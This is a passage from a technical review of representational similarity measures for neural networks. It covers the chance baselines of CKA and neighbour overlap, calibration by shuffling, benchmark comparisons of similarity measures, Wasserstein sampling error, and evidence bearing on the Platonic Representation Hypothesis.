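- −2(Σxᵢyᵢ)(Σxᵢ)(Σyᵢ)/n averages −2.
- (Σxᵢ)²(Σyᵢ)²/n² averages 1.

The total is n − 1, and dividing by (n − 1)² gives an average squared covariance of 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y pairs of units, so

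expected sum of squared covariances = d_x d_y/(n − 1).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this result in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and call its effect on similarity scores the width confounder. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units in each layer, about a million squared covariances of roughly 0.001 each add up to 1,025.

CKA divides this sum by the sizes of the two layers' own covariance matrices. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the resulting score on random data, which we can rearrange as

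CKA ≈ √(d_x/(d_x + n + 1)) × √(d_y/(d_y + n + 1)).

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the representations are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in X has probability k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in Y. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of network width.

| Inputs | Units in each layer | Baseline of linear CKA | Baseline of neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
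|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

In real layers some directions carry much more variance than others, which lowers the CKA baseline. The average CKA over all orders of the inputs is exactly √(γ_x γ_y)/(n − 1), where γ is the participation ratio, (Σsᵢ²)²/Σsᵢ⁴, computed from the layer's singular values. The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. For A and C, γ is 400/272 ≈ 1.47, which gives the 0.49 in the first table. A layer of 4,096 units with nearly all its variance in ten directions has about the same baseline as a layer of ten units.

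For two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces and n inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation averages k/(n − 1), so SVCCA's baseline depends on how many directions it keeps. A variance threshold can keep more directions in wider layers, which raises the baseline. When Gröger and colleagues fixed the number of directions in simulations, SVCCA hardly changed with width. Projection-weighted CCA approached its maximum once there were about as many units as inputs. Procrustes similarity also rose with width, but representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two tables of distances between inputs, stayed near zero.

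Sample size also affects neighbour overlap between related representations. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared an image model with a language model on up to 15 million samples. As the sample grew, overlap dropped sharply with k fixed at 1 or 10 neighbours, but was stable with k set to 1% of the samples. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that adding samples brings each input's nearest neighbours closer to it, so a fixed k tests agreement at an ever finer scale. Overlap scores from datasets of different sizes are comparable only if k grows in proportion to the number of samples.

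### What debiased CKA corrects

The diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain each input's inner product with itself, inflate CKA. In a layer of d uncorrelated units, these entries are about d, while the off-diagonal entries are about √d in magnitude and vary in sign. In very wide layers, both matrices are therefore nearly multiples of the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1 even if the layers have nothing in common.

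Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for centring. If K and L are the two matrices after this change, with row sums rᵢ and tᵢ, it replaces the usual sum of products with

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σrᵢ)(Σtᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σrᵢtᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) H(L, L)). For A and C, the bracket is 156 + 66.7 − 100 = 122.7, and it is 138.7 when either model is paired with itself, so debiased CKA is 0.88. Its average over the 24 orders is exactly 0, but single orders range from −0.85 to 1, and 8 of them give at least 0.88. Debiasing removes the average inflation but not the scatter, so a score from few inputs still needs a significance test.

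Murphy and colleagues showed what can go wrong without the correction when they compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. Ordinary CKA rose steadily through the layers of both classifiers, and it rose in the same way when they shuffled the brain data so that no recording matched its photograph. The rise alone is therefore not evidence that the layers resemble the brain. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, the real and shuffled data gave equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and for the real MEG data, and slightly positive for real functional MRI data.

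The correction matters less when there are many more inputs than units. Armenta used 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, and found a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 between shuffled pairs. By the approximation above, ordinary CKA would be at most about 0.08 at these sizes.

Debiased CKA also works better than neighbour overlap when there are few inputs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure because neighbour overlap was noisy on small sets of test questions and depended on the choice of k.

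### Calibrating any score by shuffling

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the baseline by shuffling, which works for any paired score:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and recompute the score. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, and find the critical value τ near the top. For a 5% significance level and K = 200, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
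4. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), or 0 if this is negative. Here s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1.

For example, a raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.63 if τ is 0.2, as it might be for narrow layers, but 0.25 if τ is 0.6. A perfect score stays at 1.

If the representations are unrelated, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the 201, so it exceeds τ at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

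Calibrating CKA and neighbour overlap is fast because shuffling only reorders matrices that have already been computed. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on one graphics card. Procrustes and CCA, however, require a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

### Choosing the best pair of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deeper models can look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to compare. If M scores fluctuate around an average μ with a spread of σ, their expected maximum is at most μ + 3σ√(log M). This bound grows slowly with M. Going from two 12-layer models to a 40-layer and an 80-layer model raises the number of pairs from 144 to 3,200, but √(log M) only from 2.2 to 2.8. Deeper models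 also tend to be wider, which raises μ.

To correct for choosing the highest score among many layer pairs, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest score it produces. They then compare the highest score from the unshuffled data with those from the shuffles. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best isn't enough, because in their simulations that score still rose with the number of layers.

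They tested both corrections on random data with known answers. For unrelated matrices with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns, raw scores rose with the ratio of columns to rows, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. When they added enough noise to hide the signal, raw scores remained at about 0.4–0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. For CKA, the calibrated score closely matched the debiased one.

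### The reanalysis of 204 vision–language pairs

Gröger and colleagues then applied calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models become more alike as they become more capable, even across images and text. They repeated the original test with 1,024 images and their captions, passing the captions through language models from three families and the images through vision models from five. This gave 204 pairs of models, each scored by its best pair of layers. They measured how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

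| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on global geometry. A test on video and text showed the same pattern, although neighbour overlap increased with capability only for the larger video models.

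The global trend weakened but did not always vanish. A correlation of 0.45 is still substantial, although it rests on only 12 language models and depends on the choice of vision models. Because calibrating Procrustes is slow, its figures come from a subset of 48 pairs with four vision models from one family. On that subset, the correlation for linear CKA (listed under its older name, the RV coefficient) fell further, from 0.92 to 0.31.

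The models still share some global structure, since all 204 pairs had significant similarity by both kinds of measure. Calibration weakened the tendency of global similarity to grow with capability.

The row for debiased CKA suggests that width is only part of the explanation. Debiasing already removes the average inflation due to width, yet a correlation of 0.65 remained until calibration removed it. The likely cause is the step that chooses the best layers. Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating this step can itself erase a real trend.

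The evidence that local distances differ between models is weaker. It comes from a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar. Raw scores were near 1 for all pairs, and calibrated scores were near 0. But if hardly any inputs are close enough to count, both similarity matrices are almost the identity matrix and contain little information to compare. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested distances more directly and also found that they match less well across models than neighbours do.

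Gröger and colleagues caution that similarity has no ground-truth scale, so they report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence, without claiming to prove it. They leave open why models would converge locally but not globally.

### When only some units are recorded

CKA rises when there are too few inputs and falls when there are too few units. The second effect matters mainly for brain recordings, which capture only a small fraction of the neurons. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) attribute the drop to changes in the left singular vectors. With few units, the leading vectors stay close to those of the full population, but the weaker ones mix with each other until they no longer resemble the originals.

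Debiased CKA doesn't correct this. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that when researchers record Q_x and Q_y units, its average is approximately

true CKA / √[(1 + (γ_x − 1)/Q_x)(1 + (γ_y − 1)/Q_y)],

where γ is now the participation ratio of the full population. Two perfectly aligned populations with 300 equally strong dimensions would score only 0.40 if we recorded 200 units from each. Chun and colleagues correct the score by leaving out products of a unit with itself, much as debiasing leaves out products of an input with itself. In simulations, the corrected score stayed close to 1 even with few units.

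In those simulations, each unit was a random weighted sum of the same inputs. Chun and colleagues count two populations of such units as perfectly aligned because both preserve the inputs' geometry. In a similar test, Gröger and colleagues passed shared inputs through unrelated random networks, but they treated the outputs as unrelated and found a calibrated CKA of zero. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless Gröger and colleagues' inputs had far more dimensions than their layers had units.

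Missing units can also change which model looks most like the brain. Kang and colleagues constructed one model that shares the brain's three strongest patterns and another that shares the next three. The second had the higher SVCCA score when they used the whole population, but the first scored higher when they sampled 30 neurons. CKA should be less prone to this, because in Chun and colleagues' formula, comparing fully observed models with the same recording shrinks all their scores by the same factor.

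To recover the lost similarity, Kang and colleagues assume that the variances of the population's patterns fall off as a power law. They estimate the rate of decline from the sample, calculate how much mixing to expect, and work backwards to the original overlaps. With two identical simulated populations, about 20 neurons were enough to infer a similarity close to 1. When applied to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from the visual cortex, the method raised the estimated similarity of every model tested. The true values are unknown, so this test doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

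A comparison of two artificial networks can use every unit, so it needs no such correction unless the researcher samples units to save memory.

### How many points does Wasserstein distance need?

W2 doesn't depend on how inputs are paired, so shuffling the rows leaves it unchanged and can't provide a baseline. Too few points also make identical distributions look different under W2, which is the opposite of the effect on CKA.

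Suppose n points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each point accounts for a small cube of volume 1/n, with sides of length n^(−1/d). A second sample from the same distribution puts its points elsewhere in these small cubes, so the measured W2 is roughly n^(−1/d) even though the true distance is 0.

| Points | d = 2 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
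| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.87 |

These figures leave out constant factors and, for d = 2, a slowly growing logarithm. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many points in two dimensions, but 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many in 100 dimensions.

The error can easily hide a real difference. If we draw two samples of 1,000 points from the same 100-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, each point is typically about 11 away from its nearest neighbor in the other sample, so the measured W2 is at least about 11. Moving one distribution by 1 raises the true distance from 0 to 1, but raises the measured distance by only about 0.04.

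Sampling error in the Wasserstein distance grows with the number of dimensions the points fill, not with the width of the layer, which complicates comparisons between clouds of different dimension. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity and Stability of Neural Activity Across Aging and Neurodegenerative Disease*, measured Wasserstein distances between segments of the same person's electrical brain activity and interpreted larger distances as less stable activity. Distances and dimension were both higher at the back of the head than at the front, and both rose with healthy ageing and fell in Alzheimer's disease. Sampling error would produce the same patterns even if everyone's activity were equally stable. One could check this by pooling two segments, splitting the pool at random many times, and seeing whether the distance between the original segments exceeds the distances between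 the random halves.

A better estimator can't solve the problem in general. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) prove in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* that, without further assumptions, computing W2 directly from the samples is close to the best possible method in high dimensions. They also show that far fewer points are enough if the two distributions differ only within a low-dimensional subspace, which the researcher doesn't need to know in advance. They call this assumption the spiked transport model, but conjecture that no fast algorithm can take full advantage of it.

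The computation is easy if we choose the subspace in advance. *DC4L* does this by projecting both clouds onto the same few directions before computing the distance. With five directions, halving the error takes about 32 times as many points. The method works only if the important differences lie in the directions it keeps, which isn't guaranteed even for the leading singular directions.

Slicing averages over random directions, which avoids this choice. Each projection is one-dimensional, so the error typically shrinks like 1/√n regardless of d. But sliced distances are smaller than W2. For the 100-dimensional Gaussians that are 1 apart, the sliced distance is 0.1. Slicing works best when the clouds differ in many directions.

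Fitting a Gaussian to each cloud gives a distance whose error also shrinks like 1/√n once there are many more points than dimensions. For two samples from the same 100-dimensional Gaussian, where the true distance is 0, the distance between the fitted Gaussians is about 2.3 with 1,000 points in each sample and 0.23 with 100,000. The fit misses any difference beyond means and covariances, however many points there are.

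## Which measures detect the differences that matter?

Calibration can show whether a score exceeds chance, but not whether it tracks a difference that matters. To test that, researchers need pairs of networks whose true similarity they already know, but there is no general standard for true similarity. For example, a linear readout with freely chosen weights can produce the same outputs from model A as from its rescaled copy A\*, but the two models are different to someone studying how each layer arranges its inputs.

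*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways around this problem. The first, grounding by prediction, assumes that networks with different outputs should have different representations, and tests whether a measure's scores follow the differences in output. The second, grounding by design, involves training groups of networks that should be alike within a group and different between groups, then testing whether the scores separate the groups.

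The first approach has a known weakness. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that two representations with similarity close to 1 almost always supported similar accuracy, but that representations with low similarity often did too. A measure that gives a low score to two networks with the same outputs is therefore not necessarily wrong. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) even found that, on ImageNet, global measures gave two classifiers' representations higher similarity scores on images where the classifiers' predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed.

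### Random seeds and deleted components

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour but not to other changes. The paper compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, with two simpler CCA scores in an appendix.

The first comparison used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so by this measure the seed mattered more than depth. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first, which are three layers away, while Procrustes needed a gap of four or five layers.

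Then they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original representation exceeded the typical distance between two models trained with different random seeds. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
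|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Model D shows the same effect on a small scale. It is A without its weaker component, leaving only A's first unit, but CKA between A and D is still 0.97, while the Procrustes cosine is 0.89. Ding and colleagues explain that when two representations have the same singular vectors, squared Procrustes distance is the sum of squared differences between their singular values. CKA squares the singular values first, and CCA ignores them.

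These checks assume that seeds don't matter, which isn't always true. The main benchmark instead takes the most accurate model in a collection, measures its distance to every other model, and correlates that distance with the difference in accuracy. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
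| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed (images) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computed |

HANS contains sentence pairs for which relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. Fine-tuned copies of one BERT model scored from 0 to nearly 60% on it, although they did about equally well on ordinary data. Projection-weighted CCA's sensitivity to seeds, which had looked like a fault, was useful here. No measure did well on the last three rows.

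Procrustes was always close to the best-performing measure, which is why later papers often cite this study in its favour. But its average lead on the language tests was small, with correlations of 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for projection-weighted CCA.

### Six tests and 24 measures

ReSi covers far more ground, with 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It has two tests grounded by prediction and four grounded by design:

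1. **Accuracy:** among ten networks that differ only in their seed, similarity should fall as the difference in accuracy grows.
2. **Outputs:** among the same networks, similarity should fall as their predicted class probabilities diverge.
3. **Labels:** networks trained on correct labels should be distinguishable from networks trained on partly or fully random ones.
4. **Shortcuts:** the researchers add an artificial clue to the training data that gives away the label. Networks should group by how reliable the clue was.
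5. **Augmentation:** networks should group by how heavily the researchers altered the training data.
6. **Layers:** nearby layers of one network should be more similar than distant ones.

Tests 3 to 5 use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The other columns are rank correlations. The results below are for one image classifier, ResNet18, on 100 ImageNet classes.

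| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
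| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

CKA looks best in this table but not across all the image models. Klabunde and colleagues ranked the 24 measures on every combination of test, dataset and architecture, then ordered them by median rank. The table gives the measures' positions.

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
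| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Eigenspace overlap | 18 | 23 | 14 |

Distance correlation resembles CKA but uses distances between inputs instead of inner products. It is the only measure near the top in all three columns. Eigenspace overlap adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles and divides by the larger dimension, so it depends only on the subspaces.

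A gap of a few places in ReSi's rankings means little. ReSi includes both the angle and distance versions of Procrustes, which must put pairs of networks in the same order once the matrices have length 1. Yet the angle version ranks third in vision and the distance version sixth, presumably because several measures tied.

Subspace measures did poorly partly because there were too few inputs. One of the language datasets, SST-2, has 872 validation sentences, and a BERT layer has 768 units, so at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations between two such layers must equal 1, whatever the models have learned. On this dataset, projection-weighted CCA and eigenspace overlap correlated with output similarity in the wrong direction (−0.32 and −0.21). SVCCA, which reduces the dimensions first, reached 0.47.

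How the data is prepared can matter as much as the choice of measure. On the label test for BERT, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the researchers first scaled each matrix to length 1, and 0.86 when they didn't. Scaling removes differences in the overall size of the activations, which evidently help to show whether a network has memorised random labels.

The label test also rests on the questionable premise that networks trained on random labels resemble each other. Morcos and colleagues found that memorising networks were no closer to each other than to networks trained on correct labels. If that is generally true, measures that correctly show this will score worse on the test.

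Researchers have since used ReSi to test new measures. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) turns each layer's similarity matrix into a random walk that tends to step between similar inputs. Multiplying the walks' matrices across several layers gives one walk for the whole network, which is then compared with another network's using CKA or distance correlation. The paper reports the best results so far in several language and vision settings. The multi-layer versions use more information than measures that use only the last hidden layer, which may explain some of the gain.

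### Separating families of vision models

ReSi mostly compares networks with the same architecture. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether measures can tell architectures and training methods apart. It sorts 35 image models trained on ImageNet into six families, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised transformers (which learn without labels).

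Their main statistic, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the two sets of scores. A follow-up by the same group, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, added CKA and two versions of CCA:

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 |
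| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a map from one model to the other, d′ falls as the map becomes more flexible, because measures with more flexible maps ignore more of the differences between models. Soft matching only pairs units, Procrustes allows any rotation, and linear regression allows any linear map. However, the advantage of soft matching over Procrustes depends on the statistic. In the first study, a pair from the same family outscored a pair from different families with probability 0.899 for soft matching and 0.898 for Procrustes.

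Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion reflects human intuition. Models from different families may converge on similar representations, in which case a measure that doesn't separate them is correct.

The follow-up then combined the seven measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genomics. The method builds one graph of the 35 models for each measure, with stronger links between more similar models. It repeatedly updates each graph with the average of the others, passing similarity along each model's links to its five nearest neighbours, and then averages the graphs. The fused scores reached a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. On brain scans of four people, where the task was to match the same visual region across people, fusion reached a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. The researchers left SVCCA and projection-weighted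 CCA out of the brain analysis because having far more voxels than images inflated their scores.

The size of these gains is hard to interpret because passing similarity between near neighbours tightens clusters, and d′ rises whenever the spread within groups shrinks, even if no new information has been added. Applying the same smoothing to one measure alone would show how much of the gain comes from combining measures. The fused scores also put all the self-supervised models into one cluster, although the six families separate self-supervised convolutional networks from self-supervised transformers.

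### Networks that compute the same function

A better-controlled test compares two networks built to give identical outputs. Armenta took three trained image classifiers and multiplied each unit by its own random factor between 0 and 2, adjusting the surrounding weights to keep the outputs the same. This is the same rescaling that turns A into A\*, applied to thousands of units. Armenta made 50 such copies of each classifier and compared their last hidden layers with the originals on 25,000 images.

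| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased linear CKA | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| Distance correlation | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.970 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |

All these scores would be 1 if the measures ignored the change. Procrustes distance, which should have been 0, was 23–30% of its largest possible value. Soft-matching distance was about 38% of the same maximum when put on a common scale. Armenta reports about 1% because soft matching averages over units and the maximum does not. On a common scale, soft-matching distance must be at least as large as Procrustes distance, because reordering units is one kind of rotation or reflection.

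Armenta didn't run any version of CCA, but notes that ordinary and projection-weighted CCA would give exactly 1, while SVCCA would not, because it truncates.

A measure that always returned 1 would also pass this test, so passing is not enough. CKA gave the rescaled copies scores of 0.90–0.94, compared with 0.36–0.54 for different architectures and at most 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. It therefore rated the copies as by far the closest pairs, although not as equivalent. Their scores were also much higher than the 0.47 for A and A\*, because independent random factors largely average out over thousands of units, whereas the small example rescales one unit out of two.

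### Why the benchmarks disagree

Representational similarity analysis ranks first for separating model families but 13th in ReSi's vision ranking. Both studies used image models, so the gap more likely comes from their different criteria. In the ResNet18 results, this measure was the best of the six shown at detecting augmentation and layer depth, but it barely tracked differences in output between networks trained from different seeds. It seems to detect broad changes in how a network was trained or built better than small differences between nearly identical networks.

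The same contrast appears among measures that match units. Soft matching separated the families well, but ReSi's two measures that pair units by correlation ranked 19th and 20th in vision. Networks from the same family may have more similar units than networks from different families, even if small differences between their units are only weakly related to their predictions.

In other cases, the results differ because of the models or the data. In the same six tests, CKA ranks first for language and 11th for graphs. Projection-weighted CCA ordered the layers perfectly in a graph network and in BERT (correlations of 1.00) but hardly at all in ResNet18 (0.11). That drop may come from how the data were prepared. Convolutional layers have many units, so for measures that need more inputs than units, the researchers treated image positions as separate rows and kept only one in 49. Other measures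 compared whole images.

### Choosing the measure from the task

If the best measure depends on the criterion, we can choose the criterion first and derive a measure from it. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) does this for linear prediction. It defines two representations as similar if regularised linear readouts trained on them make similar predictions, whatever the task.

The readout is ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. After scaling the centred representation to a total variance of 1, let pᵢ be the share of variance along the left singular vector uᵢ. For a list of targets y, one per input, the ridge prediction is

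ŷ = Σᵢ aᵢ(uᵢᵀy)uᵢ, where aᵢ = pᵢ/(pᵢ + λ).

The readout recovers the part of y that lies along uᵢ, shrunk by the factor aᵢ. When λ = 0 it recovers every pattern in full, and as λ grows it loses the low-variance patterns first. If the second representation has patterns wⱼ and factors bⱼ, the GULP distance is

d = ‖Σᵢ aᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ − Σⱼ bⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ‖.

In models A and C, the variance shares are 0.8 and 0.2. In A\* the same two patterns have shares of 0.2 and 0.8.

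| λ | A and B | A and C | A and A\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

With no regularisation, GULP is √2 times the chordal distance between the subspaces, so the distance between A and A\* is zero. Above λ = 0.4, C is closer to A than A\* is, as with CKA. Kornblith and colleagues had considered a similar family of measures between CCA and CKA but saw no obvious way to choose its parameter. GULP's λ can be chosen to match the regularisation of the readout that someone plans to train.

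Boix-Adserà and colleagues define the distance as the largest gap between the two readouts' predictions over all targets of a fixed size, but the formula gives an upper limit on that gap. It adds up the squared gaps over a full set of perpendicular targets, so its result is proportional to the root-mean-square gap over random targets. For A and C with λ = 0, the formula gives 1.41, while the largest gap is 1. That gap occurs when the target is A's second pattern, which A predicts perfectly and C not at all.

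"GULP: a prediction-based metric between representations" tests GULP on 37 ImageNet classifiers by training readouts to predict random numbers assigned to 5,000 images. For each ridge penalty λ tested, GULP with the same λ correlated best with the differences between the readouts' predictions on new images, ahead of CKA, CCA and projection-weighted CCA. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because GULP's formula averages over random targets.

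Other experiments show how λ affects GULP's results. On small networks trained on handwritten digits, GULP mostly grouped the networks by the rank of their representations when λ was 10⁻⁶, as CCA does, and by depth when λ was 0.01. With larger values of λ, the GULP distances between 16 networks trained from different seeds shrank steadily during training, a trend that the other distances did not show.

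GULP's main weakness is that its guarantee covers only the readout it assumes. In preliminary experiments, GULP failed to predict differences between logistic classifiers, which are also linear but minimise a different error. The bound on its sampling error grows like 1/λ³, so GULP may need many inputs when λ is small. ReSi's results provide little evidence about GULP as intended, because ReSi ran it with λ = 0, where it reduces to a form of CCA.

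### How much evidence is there for transport distances?

The tests above included few transport distances, and none included ordinary W2 between two clouds of activations.

| Test | Subspace measures | Transport measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | CCA, projection-weighted CCA | None |
| GULP | CCA, projection-weighted CCA | None |
| ReSi | SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA, eigenspace overlap, GULP with λ = 0 | None by name |
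| Wu and colleagues | None | Soft matching |
| Follow-up with fusion | SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA | Soft matching |
| Armenta | None | Soft matching, Bures, Gromov–Wasserstein (failed) |

ReSi did include some transport distances under other names. Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the two n-by-n matrices of inner products, so its results also apply to that paired form of transport. ReSi also includes the smallest distance achievable by reordering the units, which is proportional to soft-matching distance for layers of equal width. This measure ranked 16th for graphs, 10th for language and 18th for vision. The early unpaired method of Tsitsulin and colleagues, which builds on a lower bound for a version of Gromov–Wasserstein distance, ranked 17th, 21st and 17th, in the same order.

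Gromov–Wasserstein distance itself failed in Armenta's test, apparently for a numerical reason. The solver returned 0 for every pair, including the controls. Armenta had not rescaled the distances between inputs and suspects they were too large for the fixed amount of entropic smoothing. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* avoided both problems by dividing the distances by their mean and using a solver without smoothing.

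The best behavioural evidence for the Gromov–Wasserstein distance comes from vision–language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model through a small trained network called a projector. In *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which of 18 encoders would work best with a given language model without training every combination. They measured the angles between pairs of images in the encoder and between pairs of texts in the language model, rescaled both sets of angles to have the same median, and computed the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between them.

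They then trained more than 60 complete models and tested them on nine benchmarks. A small distance predicted good performance much better than the encoder's size or standalone accuracy. It also predicted performance better than representational similarity analysis, CCA or the overlap of nearest neighbours, all of which use the known pairing of images and texts.

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments. They prove a limit on how sharply the best projector has to vary between nearby inputs, and the limit is lower when the two spaces have similar geometry. However, the theorem uses the largest mismatch between distances, while the experiments use the average. The limit also includes the projector's worst error, so similar geometry doesn't guarantee a simple projector if that error is large.

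## What have these comparisons shown about trained models?

The broadest claim researchers have tested with these measures is that capable networks are converging. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching one shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things; images and texts correspond to the shadows.

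### Are capable models converging?

Huh and colleagues compared models by how much an input's nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more vision tasks had representations more similar to one another. On Wikipedia images and their captions, language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models.

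The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours of each image–caption pair. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would share about 0.1 of the ten by chance, a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

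Their theoretical argument concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the inner product of the representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, the images of two events occur together exactly as often as their captions do. An image network and a text network would then learn the same inner products up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, so linear CKA between them would be 1. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues found that alignment improved when the captions were more detailed.

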